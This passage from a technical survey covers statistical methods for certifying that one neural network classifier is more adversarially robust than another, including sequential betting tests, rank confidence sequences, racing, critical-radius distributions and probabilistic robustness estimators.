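For example, suppose that easy inputs take 10 seconds per network and that a time limit of 100 seconds leaves 3% of inputs undecided. Testing both networks then takes about 25 seconds per input, and the whole comparison takes about 63 hours. Suppose also that raising the limit to 1,000 seconds would reduce the undecided share to 2%. Even if every hard input used the full 1,000 seconds, the average would rise to 79 seconds per input, but the comparison would take only 22 hours because it would need fewer inputs.

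More time does not always help this much. Kaulen and colleagues found that the last 900 of 1,000 seconds barely affected their comparisons of training methods. Trying a different verifier, or a different attack on B, may decide more inputs than running the same one for longer. Maleki and Adibi run fast verifiers first, and when two take about the same time, they recommend starting with the one that proves more.

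The engineer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches at the start, because old inputs can be revisited. Suppose that 1,000 inputs produce 80 scores of +1 and 70 of −1. A gambler who always stakes a quarter of their wealth has about 0.1 units left. The engineer then returns to the 60 undecided results and settles half of them in A's favour, which changes the counts to 95 and 55. The gambler's wealth, recalculated with the same bets, is 216 units. Even if this gambler is one of five, the average is at least 43, which is enough to certify A without drawing another input.

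### Waiting for two separate intervals to part

A simpler rule is to track a confidence sequence for each network and stop when the two intervals no longer overlap. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) proves that a similar rule is valid for finding the class with the highest average probability as more networks are sampled from a Bayesian neural network. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain their true values at every sample size. Then, with at least the same probability, any class whose interval lies entirely above the others has the highest average probability. The same argument works for comparing the robustness of two networks.

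The rule needs far more inputs, though. If A's lower limit and B's upper limit each get half of a 5% error probability in the running example with no undecided inputs, the limits separate only after about 1,450 inputs, even with the best bets. That is eight times as many as the paired comparison needs. Most of the increase comes from giving up the pairing. Requiring the intervals to separate adds to it by guarding against A's estimate being too high and B's too low by their full margins at once, which is unlikely.

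A separate interval for each network's robustness is still useful when two laboratories tested their networks on different images, because the results then can't be paired. The intervals also show how robust each network is, which a paired test does not.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, recommend a similar rule for a different measure, the perturbation size at which a network is still robust on 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly. They suggest adding inputs and recomputing the two intervals until they no longer overlap. But the intervals are valid for only one look at the data, and the authors do not correct for repeated looks.

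Their experiment used three MNIST networks and 1,000 images with known critical radii. Reliably identifying the more robust network took about 100 inputs with intervals based on a log-normal distribution of critical radii, and at least 200 without that assumption. But they counted errors separately at each sample size, so the experiment doesn't show how often an engineer who follows their advice would make at least one error as the sample grows.

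Small samples are especially risky for this measure. With fewer than 20 inputs, the distribution-free intervals often separated two equally robust networks. At 20 inputs, the smallest observed radius still has a 36% chance of exceeding the true value that the interval should contain. An engineer who checks the intervals from the start would often stop while the sample is still this small.

### Looks planned in advance

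An engineer who tests in batches may not need a guarantee that holds at every sample size. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models at a planned series of looks at the data. It uses a method published by Stuart Pocock in 1977, which, like McPherson's, applies the same strict threshold at every look. The method assumes that the average score is approximately normally distributed, and the engineer must fix the number of looks before starting.

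A test of the method used 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. The test compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, and each comparison stopped when the difference became significant. For gaps above 2 points, stopping early usually avoided at least 60% of the evaluation. For gaps below 1.2 points, the method typically used the whole benchmark without finding a significant difference.

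Overall, the sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The comparison is uneven because the sequential method could continue to all 14,400 examples when a pair was close. It still shows the benefit of testing more examples on close pairs, since a user who picks 1,200 in advance cannot extend the test.

Arviv and colleagues also stop testing when a useful result has become unlikely. In one test, a new model had to beat the current one by at least 2 points to be worth deploying. They stopped once the model had clearly met this threshold or seemed unlikely to, and used 63% of the examples on average. Stopping for futility cannot produce a false certificate because the test ends without issuing one. An engineer comparing networks could do the same when the certifiable gap stays near zero and the verifier cannot settle any more of the undecided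 inputs.

Their scores measure accuracy, but conservative robustness scores would also work. Such scores average at most zero if A is no more robust than B, so the test would still have approximately the right error rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that if the schedule of looks is known in advance, a boundary designed for it can have more power than an e-process.

A popular Bayesian rule is to stop when the calculated probability that one option is better exceeds 95%. According to the same paper, that threshold doesn't automatically limit false positives when people can stop at any time, so researchers have to simulate each design to find one that does.

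### Ranking several networks at once

Ten networks form 45 pairs, and the comparison of each pair can produce a false verdict. Arviv and colleagues do not correct for this. Khosravi and Huo correct for it with *rank confidence sequences*, which give each model a set of possible ranks. With probability at least 95%, every model's set contains its true rank at every look.

One method assigns a gambler to each claim of the form "A is better than B", in both directions. It also lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. Each ordering implies that some of the claims are false, and the gamblers betting on those claims should not get rich if the ordering is true. The method averages these gamblers' wealth and permanently eliminates the ordering if the average reaches 20.

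Suppose there are three networks, and the gamblers betting on "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C" have 50, 12 and 4 units. All three claims are false if C ranks first, B second and A third. The three gamblers' average wealth is 22, which is above the threshold of 20, so the method eliminates this ordering even though only one of them has more than 20. If all three networks tie, the three opposite claims are false too. If the gamblers betting on those have almost nothing left, the average over all six is about 11, and the method keeps this ordering. The engineer can't yet certify that A beats B, because that requires eliminating every ordering that places B level with A or above it, which is eight of the 13 possible orderings.

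The proof involves only the true ordering. Every claim that ordering denies is false, so the wealth of each corresponding gambler is an e-process. The average of these e-processes is also an e-process, even though the gamblers all bet on the same inputs, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. As long as the true ordering survives, anything that all surviving orderings agree on is true.

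Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so listing them is impractical for larger groups. For those, Khosravi and Huo use either an optimization program that certifies the same comparisons or a faster shortcut that may certify fewer. An even simpler correction requires each gambler to reach M(M − 1)/α units, where M is the number of models. For 395 models, that is about 3.1 million units. Because wealth grows exponentially, a pair then needs only about five times as many inputs as in a single comparison with a threshold of 20.

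### Tests on 395 language models

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on published results for 395 language models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they certified 86% of the true pairwise differences after half the questions and 99.6% by the end. The top models, whose scores were close together, were harder to separate. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, they certified 50% of the differences halfway through MMLU and none halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

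The engineer can also stop testing a model once its result is settled. If the goal is to find the top three, a model that is clearly outside them doesn't need to answer more questions. The wealth of every gambler betting for or against that model then stays at its last value, and the guarantee still holds. Deciding whether each of the 395 models was in the top three took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation.

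That figure is so low mainly because most of the models were far from third place. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, the share was 31%. The 395-model run still required about four times as much evaluation in total. In a simulation, stopping each model separately used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all models had to continue until the last question was settled.

These experiments measured accuracy, with each answer marked right or wrong. The method also works with robustness scores, because it accepts any scores between 0 and 1 and allows any dependence between models. It requires the inputs to come in random order, the list of models to be fixed in advance, and every model still in the test to have a result on each input.

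When some inputs are undecided, a network has no single conservative score. An undecided input should count as non-robust when the claim is that the network is better, and as robust when the claim is that it is worse. Each gambler can therefore use the conservative score for their own claim. By the argument with the imaginary gambler, each gambler's wealth is still an e-process if their claim is false, which is all the proof for rankings requires.

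The savings in computing time could be smaller than 94% for robustness, because the networks that leave the test early may be the ones that take the least time to evaluate. An attack often breaks a weak network within seconds, while proving that a strong network is robust is slow.

### Racing for the most robust network

*Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) describes a much more aggressive way to drop networks when searching a group for the one with the highest certified accuracy. After each input, the method drops every network that has fewer proofs than the leader, even if it is only one behind.

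*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports racing 31 MNIST networks and 27 CIFAR-10 networks on 100 images each. Verifying every network on every image took 1,381 hours for MNIST and 558 for CIFAR-10. Racing took about 13 hours for each group, which was 108 times faster for MNIST and 42 times faster for CIFAR-10, and it found the network with the highest certified accuracy in both groups.

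Part of the saving comes from sorting the images. For each network, the race starts with the images whose two highest class scores are closest, since small perturbations are most likely to change those predictions. Weak networks then fail early. Without sorting, the race ended in a suboptimal choice on CIFAR-10 every time.

The race does not control its error rate. If A and B from the running example raced on randomly ordered images with no undecided inputs, the first image on which they disagreed would decide the winner, and B would win 4 times in 15 (27%). Sorting the images may improve on this, but then none of the error guarantees for paired random samples apply. The sorted images are no longer a random sample, and because each network has its own order, the networks are compared on different images until the race ends.

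The two groups were also fairly easy cases for racing. Twelve of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks were not robust on any image, so almost any method would have dropped them quickly. Some MNIST networks were robust on all 100 images, so no other network could score higher. Networks whose robustness differs by a few points would be a harder test.

König also tried F-Race, an established method that drops a network only when a statistical test finds it significantly worse. F-Race reduces the risk of dropping a good network after one unlucky image, but it repeats the test after every input at the same 5% level, so the overall chance of wrongly dropping a network can exceed 5%. Both kinds of race also count only the inputs on which robustness is proved, so they may favour a network that is easier to verify but no more robust.

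The engineer could limit the chance of wrongly dropping any network in the group to at most 5% by drawing images in random order, using conservative scores and dropping a network only when a rank confidence sequence certifies that another is better. This would be slower than the Leiden race. With 31 networks and the simple correction for all pairs, a gambler needs 18,600 units before a network can be dropped. If one network is robust on every image and another on none, the average wealth of Khosravi and Huo's five gamblers reaches that level after 29 images, while the Leiden race would drop the weaker network after one. Twenty-nine images is still less than a third of the 100 that full verification uses.

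## Comparing robustness across perturbation sizes

Every comparison so far has used one fixed perturbation size, ε. At a different ε, the other network may be more robust. The first table below gives made-up critical radii for two networks on ten inputs, in thousandths of the range from black to white. The second gives the number of inputs on which each network is robust.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
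|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 24 | 36 | 27 | 21 | 39 | 29 | 33 | 26 | 34 |
| B | 42 | 9 | 61 | 35 | 4 | 55 | 13 | 70 | 28 | 48 |

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robust | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B robust | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A's radii are all moderate, while B's vary widely. As ε grows, the number of robust inputs falls for both networks, but it falls later and more steeply for A, so the two curves cross between 0.02 and 0.03.

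The robustness curves of real networks can also cross. Bosman and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, "net" and "relu_4_1024", on the training images that each classified correctly. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in the literature, net was robust on 100% of them and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. If misclassified images are counted as non-robust, the figures are roughly 99% and 87% at ε = 0.012 and 49% and 61% at ε = 0.04, so the curves still cross.

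### Searching for the critical radius

A network that is robust at one ε is also robust at every smaller ε, so a binary search can find the critical radius. The search starts with a range that must contain the radius and runs the verifier at the midpoint. A definite answer halves the range, because a proof of robustness makes the midpoint the new lower end and an adversarial example makes it the new upper end.

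Bosman and colleagues searched 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399. Eight queries would be enough if the verifier always gave an answer, but the average was 12.7 because some queries ran out of time or memory. Running two queries at once reduced the average wait per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, but used about 25% more processor time. The wait fell because a proof at the larger ε makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller ε does the same for the larger.

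Successive queries also repeat much of the same work. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. A combination that is impossible within a large neighbourhood is also impossible within a smaller one, so later queries at smaller ε can skip it. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time per image from 316 seconds to 234. Even so, the program found the radius to within 0.001 for only 185 of 1,000 images before the time limit, compared with 160 without the saved results.

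A search that hits its limits leaves a wider range. This happened in 2.6% of Bosman and colleagues' searches on ordinary MNIST networks, but in 31% to 36% of searches on test images after they retrained two of those networks adversarially. For one adversarially trained convolutional network, it happened on every image.

Wide ranges are still usable. An input is proved robust at any ε up to the lower end of its range, is non-robust from the upper end onwards, and is undecided in between. One search therefore gives the proof and attack results at every ε. To test whether A is more robust than B, the engineer uses the lower end of each range for A and the upper end for B.

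### Robustness distributions

Bosman and colleagues call the distribution of critical radii over randomly drawn inputs a *robustness distribution*. For each ε, its cumulative curve gives the probability that an input's critical radius is below ε. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives the network's robustness at that ε, if misclassified inputs are given a negative radius.

If the curve had a known shape, a small sample would be enough to estimate the whole curve. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the radii of 12 MNIST classifiers follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between the sample's cumulative curve and a reference curve. With up to 100 images per network, the test rejected the log-normal shape for only one of the 12.

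That doesn't show that the other 11 distributions are log-normal. With 100 images, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the curves are about 14 percentage points apart somewhere. This threshold assumes that the reference curve was chosen in advance. Fitting the curve to the same radii brings it closer to them, so the test rejects even less often. A fit can therefore pass while being badly wrong about the 5% of inputs with the smallest radii, which matter most to a safety engineer.

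When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images instead of 100 for each of five networks, the log-normal shape no longer passed the test. They attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples and discrete data. Rounding the radii to steps of 0.002 may explain part of the failure, but it seems at least as likely that the larger sample revealed a real departure from the log-normal shape that 100 images were too few to show. The shape also failed on test images for all four adversarially trained versions of two fully connected MNIST networks.

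The same caution applies to their finding of no significant difference between training and test images. With 100 images in each group, the two curves would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant. The average radius was lower on the test images for 10 of the 12 networks and higher for none. The test images may have been harder by chance, since all the networks were evaluated on nearly the same images. But the lack of a significant difference is weak support for their suggestion that measuring robustness on training images is sufficient.

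### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer and colleagues summarize the distribution by its *robustness margin*, the ε at which a stated share of correctly classified inputs, usually 95%, are still robust. They argue that engineers find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than an ε. The ranking can still depend on the failure rate chosen. In the example with ten inputs, A has the larger margin at a failure rate of 20%, but B does at 50%.

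Leaving out misclassified inputs matters here too. The network relu_4_1024 misclassifies 5.9% of MNIST test images, so if those counted as failures, it could not be robust on 95% of inputs at any ε and would have no margin.

To get a confidence interval without assuming a shape, sort the n radii from smallest to largest, r₍₁₎ ≤ r₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎. Let q be the true margin for a 5% failure rate, and let K be the number of sampled radii below q. Each radius is below q with probability 5%, so K follows a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the curve. The radius r₍ₗ₎ is above q only if K is less than l, and r₍ᵤ₎ is below q only if K is at least u. Therefore

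P(r₍ₗ₎ ≤ q ≤ r₍ᵤ₎) = P(l ≤ K ≤ u − 1).

For a 95% interval, the engineer picks the largest l and the smallest u that keep the error on each side at or below 2.5%. With 100 radii, the interval runs from the smallest radius to the 11th smallest and contains q with probability 98.3%. The formula that Kielhöfer and colleagues print would start the interval at the second smallest radius, which raises the chance that q lies below the interval from 0.6% to 3.7%.

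With fewer than 72 radii, even the smallest is above q more than 2.5% of the time, so the only safe lower limit is zero. The printed formula uses the smallest radius anyway, which helps explain why its intervals often separated equally robust networks in very small samples.

The parametric method assumes that the radii are log-normal. It calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of their logarithms and estimates the logarithm of the margin as roughly m − 1.645s. A formula based on the noncentral t distribution then gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both m and s. This method uses every radius, whereas the ends of the other interval depend on only a few of the smallest.

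If the radii are log-normal, the distribution-free method needs about 1.9 times as many radii as the parametric method to reach the same precision in large samples. This agrees with the experiment on three MNIST networks, where the parametric method needed about half as many.

### When the assumed shape is wrong

If the radii are not log-normal, a larger sample narrows the parametric interval without removing its bias. Suppose that 6% of inputs have a critical radius of 0.01, and the rest follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.06 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.4. The true margin is 0.01, but the parametric estimate converges to about 0.021, so the interval eventually excludes the true value and makes the network look about twice as robust as it is. The fitted cumulative distribution is never more than about 10 percentage points from the true one, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov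 test could easily miss the problem with 100 images.

In the master's thesis *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Kielhöfer (2024) tested an earlier method that also assumed a log-normal shape. The method used about 30 images per run, and Kielhöfer compared its intervals with a distribution-free interval from about 1,000 images. On three networks, the two intervals did not overlap in 5, 19 and 14 of 100 runs, which should almost never happen if the assumption holds. Kielhöfer concludes that the assumption is too strong, although the method took only about a hundredth of the computing time.

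Besides the shape, the method's stopping rules may have contributed to these misses. The method stopped once its estimate was precise enough, which can bias the result. It also stopped if the latest radius made every candidate value appear impossible, and it then discarded that radius.

The thesis and the later paper also disagree about which network is most robust. Both compare net, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4 at a 5% failure rate. In the thesis, net_256x4 has the largest margin, between 0.017 and 0.025, compared with 0.009 to 0.017 for net. In the paper, it has the smallest margin of the three. The two works selected their 1,000 or so test images differently, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clear reversal. One of the works may have mixed up the network labels.

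### Average radius and GREAT Score

Averaging the critical radii also avoids choosing an ε. The average equals the area under the curve of robustness against ε, so it gives every ε equal weight, including those too large to matter in practice. In the ten-input example, B has a higher average than A (0.0365 against 0.030), even though A is robust on three more inputs at ε = 0.02.

*GREAT Score* tries to estimate a lower bound on this average without a verifier or an attack. It measures perturbations by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A generative model produces an image of a requested class, and the network assigns each class a confidence between 0 and 1. The image's score is

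√(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct class − highest other confidence, 0).

The network's score is the average over many generated images. Each image takes at most 0.04 seconds, compared with 4 to 61 seconds for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

The paper presents this average as a certified lower bound on the average critical radius, but its proof has a gap. The proof uses a result about shifting the generative model's random inputs as if it covered changes in the pixels. The bound can't hold in general, because if the confidences come from a softmax, multiplying all the class scores by a large number pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25 without changing the predictions or the critical radii. The paper's calibration step rescales the confidences in a similar way, and it raised one network's score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing its predictions.

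The experiments also used only 500 images per network. At 95% confidence, the paper's loose sample-size theorem guarantees the average only to within 0.80, and the tighter Hoeffding's inequality guarantees it only to within 0.08. The 17 CIFAR-10 networks had scores between 0.11 and 0.58, and all but one pair of neighbours in the ranking differed by less than 0.08.

The evidence for the score is mainly its agreement with attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 networks, the score's ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench's, and calibration raised it to 0.90. But calibration tunes the confidences to match the results of another attack, so the higher figure itself depends on an attack. The paper compares four ways of calculating calibrated confidences and uses the one that gave the best correlation. Two of the others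 gave negative correlations. On five ImageNet networks, the correlation was 0.8, with two pairs of adjacent networks in swapped order.

The score needs only a network's output confidences, so it can be a quick screening tool for online services that don't reveal their networks, but it can't certify that one network is more robust than another.

An engineer who wants to certify that A has a larger average radius than B can instead use the betting method from the sequential comparison. The engineer chooses the largest ε that matters, c, replaces any larger radius with c, and assigns a radius of zero when a network misclassifies an input. Each input's score is the lower end of A's range minus the upper end of B's, divided by c. The scores lie between −1 and 1, and they average at most zero if A's true average capped radius is no higher than B's.

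### Certifying a lead at every size in a range

A lead in the average can hide a deficit at some values of ε. To show that A is more robust at every ε in a range, the engineer can draw a *simultaneous confidence band* around each network's curve. With a stated probability, such a band contains the whole true curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives its width:

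P(the sample curve is off by more than η at any ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nη²).

Covering every ε at once requires no more inputs than covering a single ε with Hoeffding's inequality, because the two bounds have the same right-hand side. The engineer certifies A as more robust than B at each ε where the bottom of A's band is above the top of B's. With these bands, the engineer can choose the range of ε after seeing the curves.

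Their disadvantage is that they ignore the pairing. With 1,000 inputs and a total error of 5%, the sample curves must be at least 8.6 points apart throughout the range. A 7-point lead in the sample requires about 1,500 inputs.

Paired tests at several sizes can need fewer inputs. The engineer first chooses sizes ε₁ < ε₂ < … < εₖ that span the range. Robustness can only fall as ε grows, so if A's robustness at ε₂ exceeds B's at ε₁, then A is more robust than B at every ε from ε₁ to ε₂. Comparing A and B only at matching sizes would not show which is more robust at the values in between. Each input's score is A's result at the larger size minus B's result at the smaller, where a result is 1 if the network is robust on that input and 0 if it is not. The engineer runs one such test for each pair of neighbouring sizes, reusing the same critical radii.

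If A leads by 7 points and B's robustness falls by 2 points between neighbouring sizes, each test has to detect a gap of 5 points. At 15% discordance, each test needs about 365 inputs for 80% power, compared with 183 for a 7-point gap. The whole comparison needs somewhat more, because every test has to pass.

This procedure doesn't require a correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, then somewhere in the range A doesn't lead, so at least one test has a true null hypothesis. That test passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. Because the engineer certifies A only if all the tests pass, the chance of certifying A by mistake is also at most 5%.

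If the engineer tests ten perturbation sizes separately and reports whichever ones favour A, the tests need a correction, because each one is another chance for a false claim. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of inputs needed for a 7-point lead from 183 to about 346.

If the curves may cross, the engineer can test the sizes in a fixed order, starting with the smallest and stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the procedure can make a false claim only if the first test with a true null hypothesis passes by mistake. With the neighbouring-size tests, the procedure certifies that A is more robust from ε₁ up to the last size that passed. For two networks like those in the ten-input example, a large enough sample would usually certify A up to a size just below the crossing.

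## Comparisons under random perturbations

Every comparison so far has asked whether any perturbation within ε makes a network err. Answering that takes a verifier, and verifiers struggle with large networks. An engineer can instead draw perturbations at random and count the errors. For a network f and an input x with true class y, the *failure share* is

q(x) = P(f(x′) ≠ y),

where x′ is a random image within ε of x. A common choice changes each pixel by an independent random amount between −ε and ε. *Probabilistic robustness* means that the failure share is low.

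Estimating q(x) requires only the network's predictions, so it works for a network with a hundred million parameters or one available only as an online service. Each draw gives a yes-or-no result, so the binomial intervals and betting methods from earlier sections apply unchanged.

### A different question

A low failure share does not imply local robustness, and the two can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose that A errs on one perturbation in a million at each of ten inputs. B never errs at eight of them and errs on 10% of perturbations at the other two. The average failure share is 0.0001% for A and 2% for B, so A looks far better. But A is not locally robust at any of the ten inputs, while B is locally robust at eight. A thousand random perturbations per input would turn up about 200 errors for B and, 99% of the time, none for A. (A's share can't be lower at every input, because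 B's is zero at eight of them. A only has to lead on average.)

Even at a single input, the critical radius and the failure share can rank two classifiers differently. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this by drawing the decision boundaries of two classifiers around one image. The first classifier's nearest error is farther from the image than the second's, but the first misclassifies most of the images within ε, while the second misclassifies few.

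### Averaging over inputs and perturbations

A comparison of two networks now has two levels of sampling, because both the inputs and the perturbations are random. An engineer who only wants the average failure share can treat the two levels as one by drawing a new input for each trial, perturbing it once, and running both networks on the result. The trials are independent, and each gives a yes-or-no outcome for each network, so the paired tests work as before.

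Drawing m perturbations for each of n inputs gives an estimate with variance

Var(q(X))/n + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))]/(nm).

Increasing m, the number of perturbations per input, shrinks only the second term. For a fixed total number of draws, m = 1 is therefore best, and a larger m makes sense only when images are scarce.

Mu and Lim call one minus the average failure share *tower robustness*, after the tower law, by which averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. A locally robust input has a failure share of zero, so tower robustness is at least R(f), and certified accuracy is a lower bound on both. Mu and Lim also suggest using proofs where the verifier finds them and random draws elsewhere.

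They don't estimate the average directly. For each image, an exact binomial test checks whether the failure share is at most κ, with error level α. If P is the proportion of images that pass, their lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α),

and their upper bound is 1 − κ + κP/(1 − α). With their default of 10% for both κ and α, a network that passed on every image would get a lower bound of only 74%, though smaller values of κ and α raise it. The upper bound also requires the test to recognize at least 1 − α of the images that deserve to pass, which no fixed number of draws ensures when failure shares lie just below κ.

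Mu and Lim compared six training methods on the 10,000 test images each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a method called CVaR, which trains on the worst of several random perturbations, had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Adversarial training with PGD was second, at slightly above 80%. A gap between two lower bounds doesn't certify that one network is more robust than the other. A simpler way to get a certificate is to perturb each of the 10,000 images once. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimates each network's tower robustness on that test set to within 1.4 points at 95% confidence, with no κ or α to choose.

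### Scores for each class

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages over the images of one class at a time, since a network may be more robust on airplanes than on cats. Its score is the probability that a random perturbation changes the network's confidence in that class by less than a set amount. For each image, the program samples perturbations, records the network's confidence in wrong classes, and fits a normal distribution to estimate how often that confidence would be high enough to cause an error. It can therefore estimate the probability of errors that never occurred in the sample. A goodness-of-fit test supports the assumption of normality but, as with the log-normal radii, the fit can still be poor in the tail, where the errors are.

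On a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per class, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Levy and colleagues conclude that there are significant gaps between classes. Their own error analysis doesn't support this, because it allows an error of 5 percentage points in each score, about 13 times the largest gap. The analysis also estimates the range of possible scores from the spread of the observed scores. With the true range of 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an average over 100 images is accurate to within 13.6 percentage points. The airplane photographs all showed the Airbus A320-200, so that class had an easier test than the others.

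### Counting the inputs that pass

An average can hide a few inputs with very high failure shares. An engineer who cares about those can set a tolerance θ, say 1%, and compare the networks by

R_θ(f) = P(q(X) ≤ θ),

the probability that a random input passes. At θ = 0 this is worst-case robustness, apart from errors so isolated that a random draw has no chance of hitting them.

Now the two levels stay separate, because each input needs its own test. By the same reasoning as for a sample of inputs without a failure, accepting an input with error level δ after n error-free draws requires (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ, or roughly

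n ≥ ln(1/δ)/θ.

For θ = 1% and δ = 1%, that is 459 draws.

The engineer must also divide the permitted 5% chance of error between wrong verdicts on individual inputs and an unlucky sample of inputs. Suppose the percentages in the running example are pass rates at θ = 1%. One option is to require a 99% probability that all the verdicts are right, which leaves 4% for the sample. The paired test then needs about 199 inputs and therefore 398 verdicts, each with an error level of 0.0025%. At that level, accepting an input takes 1,054 error-free draws.

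Allowing a few wrong verdicts and correcting for them takes less work. The engineer scores each input conservatively, as with undecided inputs. A passes only if its test accepts the input, and B passes unless its test rejects it. If each test errs with probability at most δ, the average score exceeds the true gap by at most 2δ, so the engineer tests whether the average score is above 2δ instead of above zero. With δ = 0.1%, this takes about 194 inputs and 688 draws to accept each one, which is over a third less work. The betting version multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Z − 2δ), where Z is the score, and doesn't require choosing the number of inputs in advance.

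### Spending fewer draws on clear cases

PROVERO, a program by Baluta and colleagues, decides whether the share of random perturbations that make a network fail is at most θ or above θ + η. If the share is between the two, PROVERO may give either answer, like Wald's test in its indifference region. A simple way to decide is to estimate the share to within η/2. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and an error probability δ of 1%, this would take over 55 million draws by their formula, or more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image network.

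PROVERO's basic test tells a share of at most θ₁ from one above θ₂, using

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

draws. Comparing 10% directly with 10.1% takes 4.6 million. But if the true share is 30%, there is no need to look so closely. PROVERO first tries wide intervals on either side of θ, which need few draws, and halves them if they settle nothing. An interval below θ can only prove that the share is low enough, and one above θ + η can only prove that it is too high. The program divides δ among all the tests it might run. With a true share of 30%, it needs 4,246 draws.

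Baluta and colleagues also search for the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still accepts an input with θ = 0.1%. This size correlates strongly with the size at which attacks succeed (0.77 for PGD on one MNIST network and 0.96 on another), and they propose it as a proxy when comparing networks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, ran similar searches on 24 combinations of network and dataset and found a weaker correlation with another attack, averaging about 0.55. For two ResNets on ImageNet, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.20. The proxy may be useful on small networks, but it can't replace an attack on large ones.

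PRoA, a program by Zhang and colleagues, applies random rotations, shifts, colour changes and blurring of varying strength. It keeps sampling until it can decide, using the adaptive Hoeffding inequality, whether the probability of failure is below 5%. It counts a failure when the confidence in any class changes by at least half the gap between the top two, which is stricter than counting only wrong predictions. The table gives the percentage of 500 ImageNet photographs on which each of four networks passed, with an error level of 10⁻¹⁰ per photograph.

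| Perturbation | ResNetV2-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 54% | 49% | 43% | 41% |
| Brightness and contrast | 40% | 65% | 62% | 34% |
| Gaussian blur | 17% | 17% | 8% | 30% |

Three different networks come first, one for each kind of perturbation, so "more robust" means nothing here until the engineer names the perturbation.

The tiny error level applies to each photograph, not to the percentages, which also depend on the sample of 500 photographs. Whether ResNetV2-50's 5-point lead on rotations is more than chance depends on how often the two networks disagreed, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. The lead is almost three standard errors if they disagreed on 15% of the photographs, but only about 1.6 if they disagreed on 50%, just short of the one-sided 5% threshold.

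On rotation, blur, and brightness and contrast, PRoA used between 2,420 and 9,950 draws per photograph on average. Most of these draws are due to its Hoeffding-type bound, which requires more draws than necessary when errors are rare. Even if no perturbation causes an error, the bound needs about 6,900 draws at this error level, whereas a betting-based test that stakes half its wealth on each draw would need about 890.

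### Checking a compiled network against its original

Before a company deploys a network, a program called a compiler usually rewrites it to run faster. Because the compiler reorders the arithmetic, rounding occasionally changes the prediction. ProCerDCL, a program by Li and colleagues, estimates how often this happens. It feeds each perturbed image to both the original and the compiled network, and p is the probability that their predictions differ.

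ProCerDCL accepts if it can show that p ≤ θ, rejects if it can show that p > θ + η, and otherwise reports that the evidence is inconclusive. Unlike PROVERO, it treats either firm answer as an error when p lies between the two values. It has two stopping rules:

- The first computes an exact binomial interval at each planned check. With T checks, each interval gets an error probability of δ/T.
- The second uses a confidence sequence, so every check can use the full δ.

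Under both rules, the program stops when the interval lies entirely at or below θ or entirely above θ + η, or after a maximum number of draws. The maximum is 22,105 for θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%. The confidence sequence used 9% to 14% fewer draws in searches for the largest acceptable perturbation size on four networks.

When p is far below θ, acceptance takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/θ draws, for the same reason as in the single-input test. At δ = 1%, if the results are checked only once and show no disagreements, acceptance takes about 4,600 draws for θ = 0.1% and 46,000 for θ = 0.01%. The easiest cases in the experiments took about 12,400 and 128,800 draws, respectively. Part of the excess comes from checking the results repeatedly, but the number of draws still rises about tenfold when θ falls tenfold, as predicted.

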